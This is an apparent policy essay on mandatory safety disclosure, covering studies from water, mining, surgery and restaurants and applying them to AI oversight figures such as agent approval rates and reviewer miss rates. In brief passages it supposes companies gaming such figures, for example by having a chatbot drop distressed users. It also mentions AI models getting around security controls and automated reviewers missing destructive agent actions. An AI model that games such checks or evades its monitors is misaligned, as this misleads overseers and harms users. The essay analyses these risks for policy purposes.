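Cruise lost its permits for failing to disclose that one of its robotaxis had dragged a pedestrian. In October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of the robotaxi, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing that month, and a California State Assembly briefing records that the company lost both. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. NHTSA later fined it $1.5 million for omitting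 the dragging from its crash reports.

The DMV acted on video and information from another agency. Published figures had almost nothing to do with this outcome, because a single crash would barely have changed Cruise's crash rate and the company's initial reports omitted the most important fact. The fine shows why a reporting duty needs penalties for omissions as well as for false numbers.

Regulators have also punished companies for not reporting at all. The DMV moved to suspend the testing permit of Pegasus Technology Holdings after it failed to file a disengagement report for 2023. In an earlier dispute, Uber refused to get a testing permit and the DMV revoked its cars' registrations. TechYes' *Google waymo self driving car disengagement dmv california* suggests that Uber probably refused partly to avoid publishing its disengagements. If so, the prospect of publication led Uber to avoid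 the reporting duty rather than improve its cars.

The disengagement rates are the best test of whether publicity alone changes companies' behavior, because California published them for more than a decade without setting a maximum. Companies cared about their rates, as Waymo's 2019 announcement shows. They improved their cars greatly over those years, but they needed to anyway to run a robotaxi service. The change in behavior that people in the industry attributed to the published rates was a preference for easier routes.

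## Studies of compulsory disclosure in other industries

California published disengagement rates for more than a decade, but every company testing there had to report, so nobody can tell how the cars would have developed without the rule. Other disclosure laws covered some companies but not similar ones, so researchers can compare how much each group changed after the law took effect, a method called difference-in-differences. If violations fall by 40% at companies that have to publish and by 10% at companies that don't, researchers attribute roughly the extra 30 percentage points to the law. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law, and most disputes about these studies concern that assumption.

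### Water suppliers and mines

Since 1999, community water suppliers in the United States have had to produce an annual customer report listing contaminants and any violations of federal standards. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people must mail it, and smaller ones can post it in a public place. Bennear and Olmstead, in *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, compared the two groups in Massachusetts. The large suppliers had been violating the standards about once every two years. Mailing the reports reduced their violations by 30–44%, and the more serious health violations by 40–57%. The full paper, *The impacts of the "right to know"* (2008), covers 517 suppliers from 1990 to 2003.

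Customers could hardly punish a bad supplier by leaving without moving to another town. They could buy bottled water, but people drink only a tiny fraction of the water they use at home. Bennear and Olmstead therefore suspected that suppliers feared a political reaction. They doubted that suppliers learned anything from writing the reports, because suppliers already had to report violations to the state.

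By contrast, a later national study, *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023), found that disclosure reduced health violations by about a third. It matched similar suppliers on either side of each size threshold. The reduction lasted at least four years, the longest period the data covered. Having to publish seemed to matter more than whether the supplier mailed the report or put it online. The effect didn't vary with customers' race, income or politics, which makes political pressure a less likely explanation. The researchers now think that measuring and reporting probably led suppliers to improve their own processes, but they had no data on what suppliers did.

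The study also checked whether water suppliers had improved one figure at the expense of another. Disinfectants kill microbes but create by-products that may cause cancer, so a supplier could avoid microbial violations by using too much disinfectant. The study found no sign of this.

The study's main weakness is its violation data. An audit estimated that states correctly reported only 76% of health violations to the federal government. Suppliers may also choose their samples strategically, as earlier research observed. Suppose a rule allows up to 5% of samples to test positive, and a supplier has three positives out of 40, or 7.5%. If it takes another 21 samples at its cleanest sites and all test negative, it will have three positives out of 61, or 4.9%, and no violation to report. Baker and colleagues could not check for this because doing so would have required paper records for each of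 more than 46,000 suppliers.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners registered with the SEC to include their safety citations from government inspectors in their financial reports, and to announce any "imminent danger" order within four business days. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners don't file with the SEC. Citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% and injuries fell by 13% relative to the other mines. The safety gains came with lower productivity in coal mines, which raised labor costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

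Anyone could already look up the same citations on the mine safety regulator's website. But few people visited the website, and it listed the citations mine by mine, so piecing together a company's record took some work. The new filings brought that record to investors' attention. A company's share price fell by an average of 0.41% around the announcement of an imminent danger order, a loss of about $4 million for a company worth $1 billion, and mutual funds reduced their holdings.

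Congress passed the requirement after an accident at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. Public anger might have pushed SEC-registered owners to improve more than others, even without the filings. To test this, Christensen and colleagues looked at a 2006 law that followed similar accidents but applied to every mine, and found that SEC-registered owners and others had responded alike. This makes public anger a less likely explanation, though the accidents that prompted the 2006 law killed fewer people and may have caused less anger.

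### Press releases and local pressure

The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts inspect fewer than 1% of workplaces a year. In May 2009, OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff, $40,000 in most regions. A factory fined $41,000 was probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the first was likely to appear in the local newspaper. OSHA didn't announce the cutoff, so employers had no special reason to bargain a penalty down to just below it.

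*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this cutoff to study how publicity about one workplace affected its neighbors. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson worked, a press release led to 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometers. The effect weakened with distance but extended to 50 kilometers, and injuries also fell. In Johnson's 2017 draft, the 73% amounted to 1.7 fewer violations per workplace, which implies about 2.3 violations per workplace without the press release.

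Johnson estimates in the published paper that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the improvement from one press release. In the draft, the figure was 40 or more, although the effect was the same 73%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how Johnson converted the effect into inspections, and it deserves less confidence than the effect itself.

Neighboring employers improved only in areas with strong labor unions, whether or not their own workers belonged to one. This suggests that employers worried about how workers would use the publicity. If managers had only been reacting to news of large OSHA penalties, those in areas with weak unions should have responded too. The results come from penalties near the cutoff, so they don't show what publicizing minor violations would do. A regulator could publicize serious AI failures in the same way, but it would first need the power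 to inspect AI companies and establish what happened.

Local pressure also seems to have mattered in fracking, which extracts oil and gas by forcing fluid into rock. Fracking wells produce large amounts of toxic, salty wastewater. Starting around 2010, many states made companies disclose the location, operator and chemicals of each new well. *Internalizing Externalities* (Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon, 2025) analyzed about 325,000 water measurements from 16 states, comparing watersheds with fracking to nearby ones without it. After the rules took effect, concentrations of salts typical of fracking wastewater fell by 9–14%. These salts usually spike three to six months after drilling begins, and the spikes shrank by 22%. Spills also became less common.

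Fracking operators did not have to disclose how much they polluted, so they had no pollution figure to manipulate. The study used measurements from water monitoring stations. Outsiders mainly learned from the disclosures who was drilling where and with which chemicals, which made it easier to test the right streams and blame the right company. Water quality improved more in counties with a local newspaper or environmental group, and anti-fracking protests became more common after the rules began.

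States might have adopted these rules because of public anger that would have changed operators' behavior anyway. Bonetti and colleagues tested several versions of this explanation and concluded that the timing of the rules was plausibly unrelated to such anger. Salt levels also didn't fall significantly in watersheds with only conventional drilling, which the rules didn't cover. The evidence that local pressure caused the improvement is weaker, because counties with and without newspapers differ in many other ways.

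An equivalent rule for AI would make businesses disclose which model and version they use in a product and what the product can do without approval. Researchers could then test the same setup themselves.

### Food labels and changed recipes

Food companies can respond to a label by changing the recipe. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices*, a review that includes 26 articles on this subject, found that the response varied with the type of label. Some labels help shoppers interpret the contents, for example by showing a red light when a food is high in salt. All but one of the articles on such labels found that companies had changed their products, most often by reducing sodium, though the size of the changes varied. Two studies of labels that only listed nutrient amounts found no effect. Another study compared both types on foods that the government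 had targeted, and only the foods with traffic-light labels showed a consistent fall in sodium.

Plain figures can work when shoppers already know what they want to avoid. The United States required labels to list trans fats from January 2006. *How Much Can Product Reformulation Improve Diet Quality in Households with Children and Adolescents?* reports that manufacturers then removed much of the trans fat from packaged foods. The rule applied nationwide, so there was no comparison group, and companies may also have been reacting to news about the health risks.

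A clear warning doesn't always lead to change either. New York City made chain restaurants put a warning icon next to very salty dishes. *Changes in consumer purchasing patterns at New York City chain restaurants* cites an evaluation by Sisti and colleagues, who found no reduction in the number of these dishes about a year later.

Most customers can't tell whether an approval rate of 97% is good, so publishing it has the same problem as a label that only lists amounts. A regulator could turn miss rates into grades, but it would need to decide how many dangerous actions an acceptable product may let through.

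### Surgeons and sick patients

Disclosure can also lead providers to turn people away. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in 1992. Both adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon can often see signs of risk that don't appear in the data.

Suppose 1,000 patients need surgery. For 800 of them the risk of dying in surgery is 2%, and for the other 200 it is 10%, but the state's data don't show which patients are high-risk. If surgeons operate on everyone, 36 patients die and the published death rate is 3.6%. If surgeons refuse half of the high-risk patients, 26 of the remaining 900 die and the published rate falls to 2.9%. But high-risk patients have a 20% risk of dying without surgery, so 20 of the 100 refused patients also die, and total deaths rise to 46.

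Early studies of New York's reports credited them with dramatic improvements in care. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) pointed out that those studies counted only patients who had surgery. It instead studied elderly heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery afterwards. Because a heart attack is an emergency, hospitals can't easily choose which of these patients to admit. The paper compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states from 1987 to 1994.

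The reports improved the matching of patients with hospitals, as intended. But surgery also shifted toward healthier patients, and according to the University of Bristol's summary of the paper, hospitals gave severely ill patients less effective treatments instead. Overall, costs rose and patients' health got worse, especially among the sickest. In an earlier survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of surgeons said that because of the reports they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

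The study covers only the first few years and only elderly patients. Hospitals may have improved later, and the researchers limit their conclusion to the short run. The study also relies on two states, so other events in New York or Pennsylvania at the time could have affected the results.

AI companies could select their cases too. A chatbot company that had to publish how often its product responds badly to suicidal users could make the chatbot end the conversation at the first sign of distress. The company would then have few bad responses to report, but many users would lose help they might have received. Dranove and colleagues' remedy would also work here. The company would have to report on everyone who showed signs of distress, including those whose conversations the chatbot ended.

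### The dispute over Los Angeles restaurant grades

Los Angeles County's restaurant hygiene grades were for years the best-known success of compulsory disclosure. In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Within a month, the county voted to make restaurants display their inspection grade as a letter in the window. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that the grades raised inspection scores by about 5%. Restaurants with an A earned 5% more than those with a B, whereas revenue had not responded to hygiene scores before the grades were displayed. The most influential finding was that hospitalizations for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

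Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999 and found that restaurant grading reduced foodborne illness. Officials and commentators cited this finding in 61% of the debates over grading identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019), but the paper's own analysis suggests that the finding was probably wrong. Ho and colleagues collected decades of additional data and found that Southern California had suffered the state's largest recorded salmonella outbreak shortly before the period Jin and Leslie studied. The main source appeared to be contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. Illness then fell across the region, including in neighboring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants.

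| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles introduces grades) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of Southern California as if that region had introduced grades in 1998, and they found about the same "effect" as in Los Angeles.

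In their 2019 reply, Jin and Leslie defend the original conclusion that hospitalizations fell relative to the rest of California. But they accept that the fall was not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggest that the Los Angeles grades may have improved hygiene there too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) give a more convincing explanation in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*. They argue that in a region of more than 55,000 square miles, any effect of the Los Angeles grades on restaurants elsewhere should have appeared first in Los Angeles and spread gradually. Instead, the decline had begun years before the grades and was just as large elsewhere.

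Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so those findings still stand. But higher scores may reflect more lenient inspectors rather than cleaner kitchens. The Transparency Policy Project (2015) reports that Ho's earlier research found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. The Los Angeles grades might also have prevented some illness, but too little to detect. When Ho's team planned a randomized trial of restaurant grades in Seattle, they found that hospitalizations varied so much by chance that even a 20% effect would have been hard to detect. Serious harm from AI agents may be rare enough to cause the same problem.

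### Pollution figures that companies report themselves

The Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, makes US factories report how much of certain chemicals they release. Reported emissions fell greatly, but *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) found that the Environmental Protection Agency's air monitors did not always show the large drops that factories reported.

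They also looked at the first digits of the figures. In many natural sets of numbers, about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. People who invent or guess numbers tend to spread the first digits more evenly. The monitors' readings for lead and nitric acid followed the expected pattern, but the factories' reports did not, which suggests the factories were not estimating those emissions accurately. The test can't distinguish fraud from careless estimates.

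Some errors made companies look worse than they were. A document published by NACWA, an association of wastewater utilities, describes factories that reported releasing acids they had used up in treating wastewater, when they should have reported zero. Reporting can also become more accurate, as Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) found for lead emissions in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*.

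A decline in an AI company's published incident count would have the same weakness, and outsiders would have no equivalent of an air monitor to check it against, except perhaps customers' own reports.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

All these laws rely on publicity to change behavior. Aviation also collects safety information by keeping reports confidential. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, such as a pilot descending to the wrong altitude when no other plane is nearby. Often only the people involved know about it, so others can learn from the mistake only if those people admit it.

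Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report safety incidents to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and pilots. NASA cannot punish anyone who reports, and it removes their names before sharing what it learns. The FAA also generally waives the penalty for a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

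Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, call this system the "gold standard" for voluntary reporting to an agency that isn't a regulator. They reviewed incident reporting in nine US industries, including nuclear power, pharmaceuticals and rail. Few systems try both to learn from incidents and to hold someone responsible for them, because people who expect a fine are less willing to report. Regulators may also not want many reports if a high number would make them look bad.

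Publishing the number of reports could discourage reporting in the same way as a fine. Suppose employees of an AI company see 1,000 near misses a year, such as an agent almost deleting a customer's database, and report 800 of them because the reports are confidential. The company then has to publish the count. Managers start asking why their team's number is so high, and employees report only 200. The count falls by three-quarters, but the product is no safer and the company learns about far fewer near misses.

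Confidential reports can't show how often near misses happen, because nobody knows what share people report. They also don't warn customers who are choosing between products. Wei and Heim note that reports from the public to a regulator have improved product safety, especially when the regulator could act on them.

Aviation therefore has several systems, some run by regulators and some not. AI companies could similarly publish some information and collect the rest in confidence. Software logs already record approvals, interruptions and blocked commands, so a company can publish their rates without asking anyone to admit a mistake. Only the programmer can explain why they approved a destructive command, and they are more likely to do so in confidence. State incident reporting for frontier models collects little information of this kind, since California's rules mostly concern events that have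 already caused death or injury.

### Which conditions AI products meet

The next table compares some of these figures with two that AI companies must already publish or will soon have to. The last column gives one easy way to improve each figure, which in some cases would also improve safety.

| Figure | Who produces it | Who might act on it | A cheap way to improve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water violations | Suppliers, whose states oversee them | Customers, local politicians | Treat water more carefully, or choose samples strategically |
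| Mine citations | Federal inspectors | Investors | Fix hazards |
| Surgical death rates | State agencies, from hospital data | Patients, insurers | Refuse the sickest patients |
| Restaurant grades | County inspectors | Diners | Clean the kitchen |
| Toxic releases | Factories | Neighbors, journalists | Use a different estimate |
| Crisis referrals | Chatbot companies | Parents, journalists | Change the detector |
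| Miss rate for dangerous actions | AI companies | Business customers | Choose easier test cases |

Outside verification is the condition that AI products most clearly lack. Inspectors produced the figures on mines and workplaces, and monitoring stations provided the data on fracking. None of the state laws that require figures on chatbots or frontier models to be published requires anyone to check them. But verification alone is not enough. The surgical death rates were based on detailed clinical data, but the problem was which patients the surgeons had accepted.

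AI companies also lack a figure with a clear, shared meaning. In the studies of water, mines and workplaces, the public learned about violations of existing safety rules. Customers didn't need to know how much of a chemical was dangerous, because the law had already set a limit. An AI company whose reviewer misses 17% of dangerous actions isn't breaking any such limit. Bennear and Olmstead describe disclosure as complementing pollution rules rather than replacing them, so their results may not carry over to a market with few rules. Fracking is an encouraging exception because it improved with minimal federal regulation and no simple score.

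Some people could act on AI safety figures, but they are not organized like the groups that responded to disclosure in other industries. Fracking companies faced protests in the counties where they drilled, and employers near a publicized workplace worried about their own workers. People harmed by a chatbot or coding agent are scattered across the world and may never hear of one another. Large business customers are in a better position because they can test a product and bargain over its terms. National journalists also follow AI companies closely, which may partly make up for the lack of local pressure.

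Some fixes to AI products are easy to make. A mine owner has to repair equipment and train workers at each site, whereas an AI company can change a default setting for millions of users at once. Anthropic made auto mode the default a week after announcing it. A company could as easily make its agent back up files before deleting them, or prevent users from approving all shell commands with a single rule. But it can also quickly change a detector or the definition of a session, and outsiders might be unable to tell whether the published figure fell because of such a change or because the product became safer.

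## Why firms resist: letters, lobbying and lawsuits

Makers of self-driving vehicles provide the clearest record of companies refusing to disclose an oversight figure. In February 2026, Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, sent seven of them 14 questions about remote assistance (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). He asked how often vehicles call on remote staff, "for example, number of sessions per vehicle-mile or per trip", and what share of those sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan. All seven replied, but none gave either figure.

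The companies were free to refuse, because a single senator can't compel an answer. Most were open about other things, such as drug tests and driver's licenses. Markey's office published the replies together, starting with the one from Aurora (2026), which develops self-driving trucks.

| Company | What it wrote about frequency | Reason for withholding the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Requests per mile have fallen | Trade secret; the raw number is "not material" to judging the system |
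| May Mobility | The rate keeps changing | Confidential; not comparable and could mislead |
| Tesla | Nothing; it skipped the question | Trade secrets, without saying which answers would reveal them |
| Nuro | Its system handles most driving alone | Security, privacy and proprietary information |
| Aurora | It "varies" | Proprietary information; offered a private briefing |
| Motional | One type of request fell from about 90% of the total to 6% | None |
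| Zoox | Nothing | None |

Motional's percentages don't show whether its cars need less help, though they sound like progress. Suppose the cars made 1,000 requests in 2022, 900 of them about unusual obstacles. If obstacles now account for 6% of requests, the total could have fallen to about 106, with other requests steady at 100, or stayed at 1,000, with other requests rising to 940.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, accuses the companies of hiding their vehicles' "true level of autonomy". The refusals are consistent with that, but they don't show that the vehicles need frequent help. Frequent help isn't necessarily dangerous either. In a letter asking the federal car safety regulator to investigate, the office acknowledged that remote assistance may be an important backup.

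The public still has good reason to want the number. Every company assured Markey that its vehicles would reject unsafe advice, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant. If one in 10,000 pieces of advice were that bad, a fleet that received 1,000 pieces a week would have an error like this about every ten weeks, while a fleet that received 100,000 would have ten a week.

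Markey learned more by asking in person at a Senate hearing the day after he sent the letters. Waymo's chief safety officer revealed there that some of the company's remote assistants work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Markey's office has since promised a bill on remote assistance with "robust reporting requirements" (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). In January, it announced a separate bill that would make companies report mileage, unplanned stops and injuries (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

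AI companies could give most of the same reasons for withholding approval rates or miss rates. Some of these reasons would apply under any rule, but others would be much weaker if a law required only aggregated or delayed figures, set common definitions or protected companies that report in good faith.

### Secrets, attackers and privacy

Waymo gave the most detailed argument for secrecy. It tracks requests for help by city and time of day and wrote that disclosing the data would give competitors "deep insights" into its engineering progress and growth plans. For example, if requests per mile halved in Phoenix but not in Los Angeles, a rival could guess where Waymo would add cars next.

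A single national figure, published after a six-month delay, would reveal much less. Waymo has also already disclosed some of what a rival would want. It described its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, but said in the same letter that it has about 70 assistants on duty at any time and more than 3,000 vehicles in its fleet, or roughly one assistant for every 43 vehicles.

The letter contains enough information for a rough estimate of the number Waymo withheld. Its fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week. If each request takes an assistant one minute, assistants handle about one request for every 11 miles if they are busy half the time, or one for every 113 miles if they are busy 5% of the time. A competitor with its own remote staff could probably narrow this range, but passengers and legislators could not.

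Part of Waymo's objection would still apply even if the data were aggregated and published after a delay. A company that has spent years reducing its need for help has more to lose from a common disclosure rule than a newcomer, because rivals would learn what rate of help is achievable, though not how to achieve it.

The secrecy argument is weaker for approval rates. Anthropic, OpenAI and the makers of Cursor have all published how often a user or an automated reviewer approves or blocks an agent's actions, so a competitor would struggle to show that its own rates are valuable secrets. The competitor could make a better case for withholding an automated reviewer's instructions or the cases used to test it.

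Nuro wrote that answering in detail could "create security vulnerabilities". That is a good reason to withhold some of what Markey requested, such as what a vehicle does when it loses its connection, but not how often vehicles need remote assistance. A hacker would learn almost nothing about how to break into the system from knowing that a car needs help every 50 miles.

A miss rate for an AI safeguard could be more useful to attackers, especially if the company broke it down by type of attack. OpenAI's figures for Codex suggest that its automated reviewer misses destructive deletions much more often than attempts to steal secrets. A law could require companies to publish the overall rate immediately and the breakdown 90 days later, giving them time to fix the weakest category. The delay would not fully solve the problem, because companies may be unable to fix some weaknesses in that time.

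Secrecy also creates security risks. Ben Colman, who runs a company that detects deepfakes, told Bloomberg Government that when organizations hide security problems, only the attackers know about them (*Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, 2025). This is a good argument for disclosing weaknesses that attackers have already used, but a weaker one for disclosing those that nobody outside the company has found.

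Nuro also mentioned privacy, although a total number of requests doesn't identify anyone. Chatbot figures need more care, because if a report showed that one user in a small town had received a crisis-referral notification, neighbors might guess who it was. A law could prevent this by requiring only national totals, or by letting companies withhold any count below ten.

Neither rule would protect privacy while the company collects the data. To estimate how many users are suicidal, a company has to analyze their conversations. OpenAI already does this, but a company that deliberately keeps no conversations might have to start storing or scanning them. A law that requires this measurement would therefore have to exempt such companies or accept some loss of privacy.

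### Misleading figures

May Mobility wrote that companies don't measure remote assistance in a standard way, so the numbers "aren't comparable and could be misleading". Waymo explained that the numbers could mislead because its cars sometimes ask for help even when they could confidently proceed, and they resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an assistant answers.

Suppose company A's cars request help 50 times per 1,000 miles but resolve 45 of those requests on their own. Company B's cars request help ten times over the same distance and wait for an answer each time. A's cars make five times as many requests as B's but receive half as much help. Ranking the companies by requests would reward those whose cars guess instead of requesting help they need, much as California's disengagement reports rewarded drivers who waited too long to take over.

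Markey had partly allowed for this by also asking what share of sessions changed the driving plan. Waymo could have answered both questions and explained the difference. May Mobility's complaint about standards is a better argument for having a regulator define the figure than for keeping it secret.

Self-driving companies can agree on definitions when they want to. In 2023 a consortium of them published a best practice that distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. Aurora says it led the effort to write clear definitions, and Waymo hired TÜV SÜD, a certification company, to audit its program against them. The distinction helps both companies because it supports their claim that nobody is driving their vehicles remotely. They have less to gain from a standard way to count requests for remote assistance.

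Different definitions might also explain a discrepancy that Markey's office noted in its letters. A former Waymo remote operator reportedly said in 2021 that he had to "disengage" the system around 30 times a day, but Waymo reported only 21 disengagements in California for all of 2020. Both numbers could be right if he was describing advice to cars that stayed in automated mode.

Publishing incident counts can hurt the company that looks hardest for problems, another fair objection, though none of the seven companies raised it. Also publishing the share of activity that each company monitors would reduce this effect. Withholding data can hurt careful companies too. Sean McGregor, who founded a public database of AI incidents, told Bloomberg Government that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm caused by the least responsible one.

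Size thresholds would address most of the concern about small companies, but lawmakers don't always include them. California's training data law, AB 2013, has none, although the summaries it requires probably cost less to produce than a reliable miss rate.

### Fear of lawsuits

In December 2025 the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, called for a national database of AI incidents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that disclosure mandates "can backfire" and fail to produce useful information. He thought the proposal would be hard to pass because sweeping requirements would burden companies and reporting could lead to lawsuits.

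Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society replied that a well-designed system would reduce the risk of litigation. A company sued for negligence has to show that it acted reasonably, and a record of reporting incidents, learning from them and making improvements would be evidence of due diligence.

Thierer and Jeanmarie are both partly right, because the effect of disclosure depends on what the company does after it finds a problem. Suppose three companies sell agents whose reviewers miss 12% of dangerous actions. The first measures the rate, publishes it and halves it within a month. The second publishes it and does nothing for a year. The third never measures it. The first company could use its report to defend itself, but a customer who loses data could use the second company's report to show that the company knew about the danger. The third has no figure to be used against it, so under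 a voluntary system it may have the safest legal position.

A law that made all three measure and publish the rate would remove the third company's advantage. Fear of lawsuits therefore explains well why companies don't volunteer figures, but it is a weaker argument against requiring everyone to publish them.

Secrecy doesn't fully protect a company in court, because plaintiffs can demand its internal records. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that its systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but took no further action. The America First Policy Institute's *AI Transparency* points out that the public learned that number through the lawsuit.

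The institute wants more public data partly so that courts can use it. If companies had to publish their safeguards, test results and incidents, a court could compare a defendant with the rest of the industry. Companies worried about lawsuits will see this as confirming their fears. Their complaint is legitimate if the law lets people sue over small mistakes in a report, but much weaker if it only holds companies liable for dangers they knew about and ignored.

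A law can treat these cases differently. For example, it could punish only false or reckless statements and bar plaintiffs from using the report itself as proof of negligence, while still letting them investigate the underlying events. California's 2022 law on social media reports, AB 587, required judges setting a penalty to consider whether the company had made a reasonable, good-faith attempt to comply. Such protections would not, and should not, satisfy a company that only wants to keep evidence of a known danger out of court.

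Thierer and Jeanmarie are closer on scope than their comments suggest. Thierer favors a narrower focus on critical incidents. Jeanmarie would require reports only for serious events, such as deaths or disruption of critical infrastructure, and leave near misses to voluntary reporting. Neither proposal would require companies to publish routine figures such as approval rates.

### Support from the right, the left and AI companies

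Disclosure has support from both parties, for different reasons. The America First Policy Institute, founded by former Trump administration officials, wants Congress to make AI developers publish test results, critical incidents and evidence of how well their safeguards work. Its reasons include children's safety and a belief that chatbots lean left. Markey, a liberal Democrat, mainly cites road safety. The two main federal transparency bills, H.R. 8094 in the House and the AI Systems Transparency Act in the Senate, both have sponsors from each party.

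AI companies have also asked for federal rules. In September 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, urged Congress to require common testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and monitoring for misaligned behavior. OpenAI also wanted companies to give prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026).

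Stanciuc is skeptical, noting that companies that ask for regulation usually want a particular kind. OpenAI can afford tests and assessments more easily than a startup can, and one national standard would be simpler to follow than many state laws. But OpenAI was also asking Congress to bind it to rules it could have avoided by staying silent, and it had pushed to toughen a California law it originally opposed.

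None of the measures on OpenAI's list would clearly require companies to publish regular figures on how their products perform in daily use. TechNet, an industry group, has likewise accepted the general idea of transparency more readily than specific metrics. It supports federal transparency rules but opposed California's chatbot reports.

### The law of compelled speech

Companies that fail to stop a disclosure law can challenge it in court. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people or companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that courts apply to disclosure laws.

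| Test | When it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what someone must say | A compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it |
| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | Commercial speech | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures | A reasonable connection to a substantial interest, without an undue burden |

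The choice of test often decides the case, because laws rarely survive strict scrutiny but most disclosure laws survive the *Zauderer* test. That test comes from a 1985 case about a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to add that they might still owe court costs.

For years, courts usually applied this lenient test to factual disclosures by businesses. But in 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required at pregnancy centers, because the notices concerned abortion and were therefore controversial. Lower courts have since disagreed about what counts as controversial. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a city's warning about cell phone radiation in 2019. But courts have blocked cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate and for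 acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, because scientists disagree about the risk.

AB 587 has the most direct lessons for AI metrics. It required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation and three other categories of content. They also had to publish their terms of service and tell the state how many posts they had flagged, removed or restored on appeal. X Corp., which owns the social network X, sued. A trial judge refused to block the law, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024).

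California argued that the law was only a transparency measure. The judges replied that the question was "transparency into what?" They decided that a company's opinion on what counts as hate speech or misinformation is not commercial speech, even if users would like to know it before choosing a platform. If users' interest were enough, they reasoned, a state could also force a company to reveal its managers' political affiliations. The judges therefore applied strict scrutiny and found that the law probably failed it, because California could have informed consumers in less intrusive ways.

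The ruling also covered the counts of flagged posts. Counting posts is normally a factual exercise, but the law required companies to sort them into the disputed categories. The judges did not decide whether California could require companies to disclose their terms of service or describe how they enforce them. They also distinguished AB 587 from a Texas law that required general statistics on content moderation without singling out controversial topics.

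The Ninth Circuit's approach may not last. *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, observes that the Supreme Court is increasingly signaling that it would treat all compelled corporate speech as commercial. That would make disclosure laws easier for states to defend.

In a related case closer to the chatbot laws, the same court in August 2024 blocked a California requirement that online companies assess how their services might expose children to harmful content. AEI, a conservative think tank, calls this another compelled-speech defeat for the state. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that the reports required companies to give an opinion on what was harmful. A law that made chatbot companies report "harmful conversations with minors" could have the same weakness.

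### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

The first major test of an AI disclosure law is still in progress. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train their models. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, claiming that the law compels speech and violates the Fifth Amendment by taking its trade secrets without compensation (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). The company also argues that the law is too vague.

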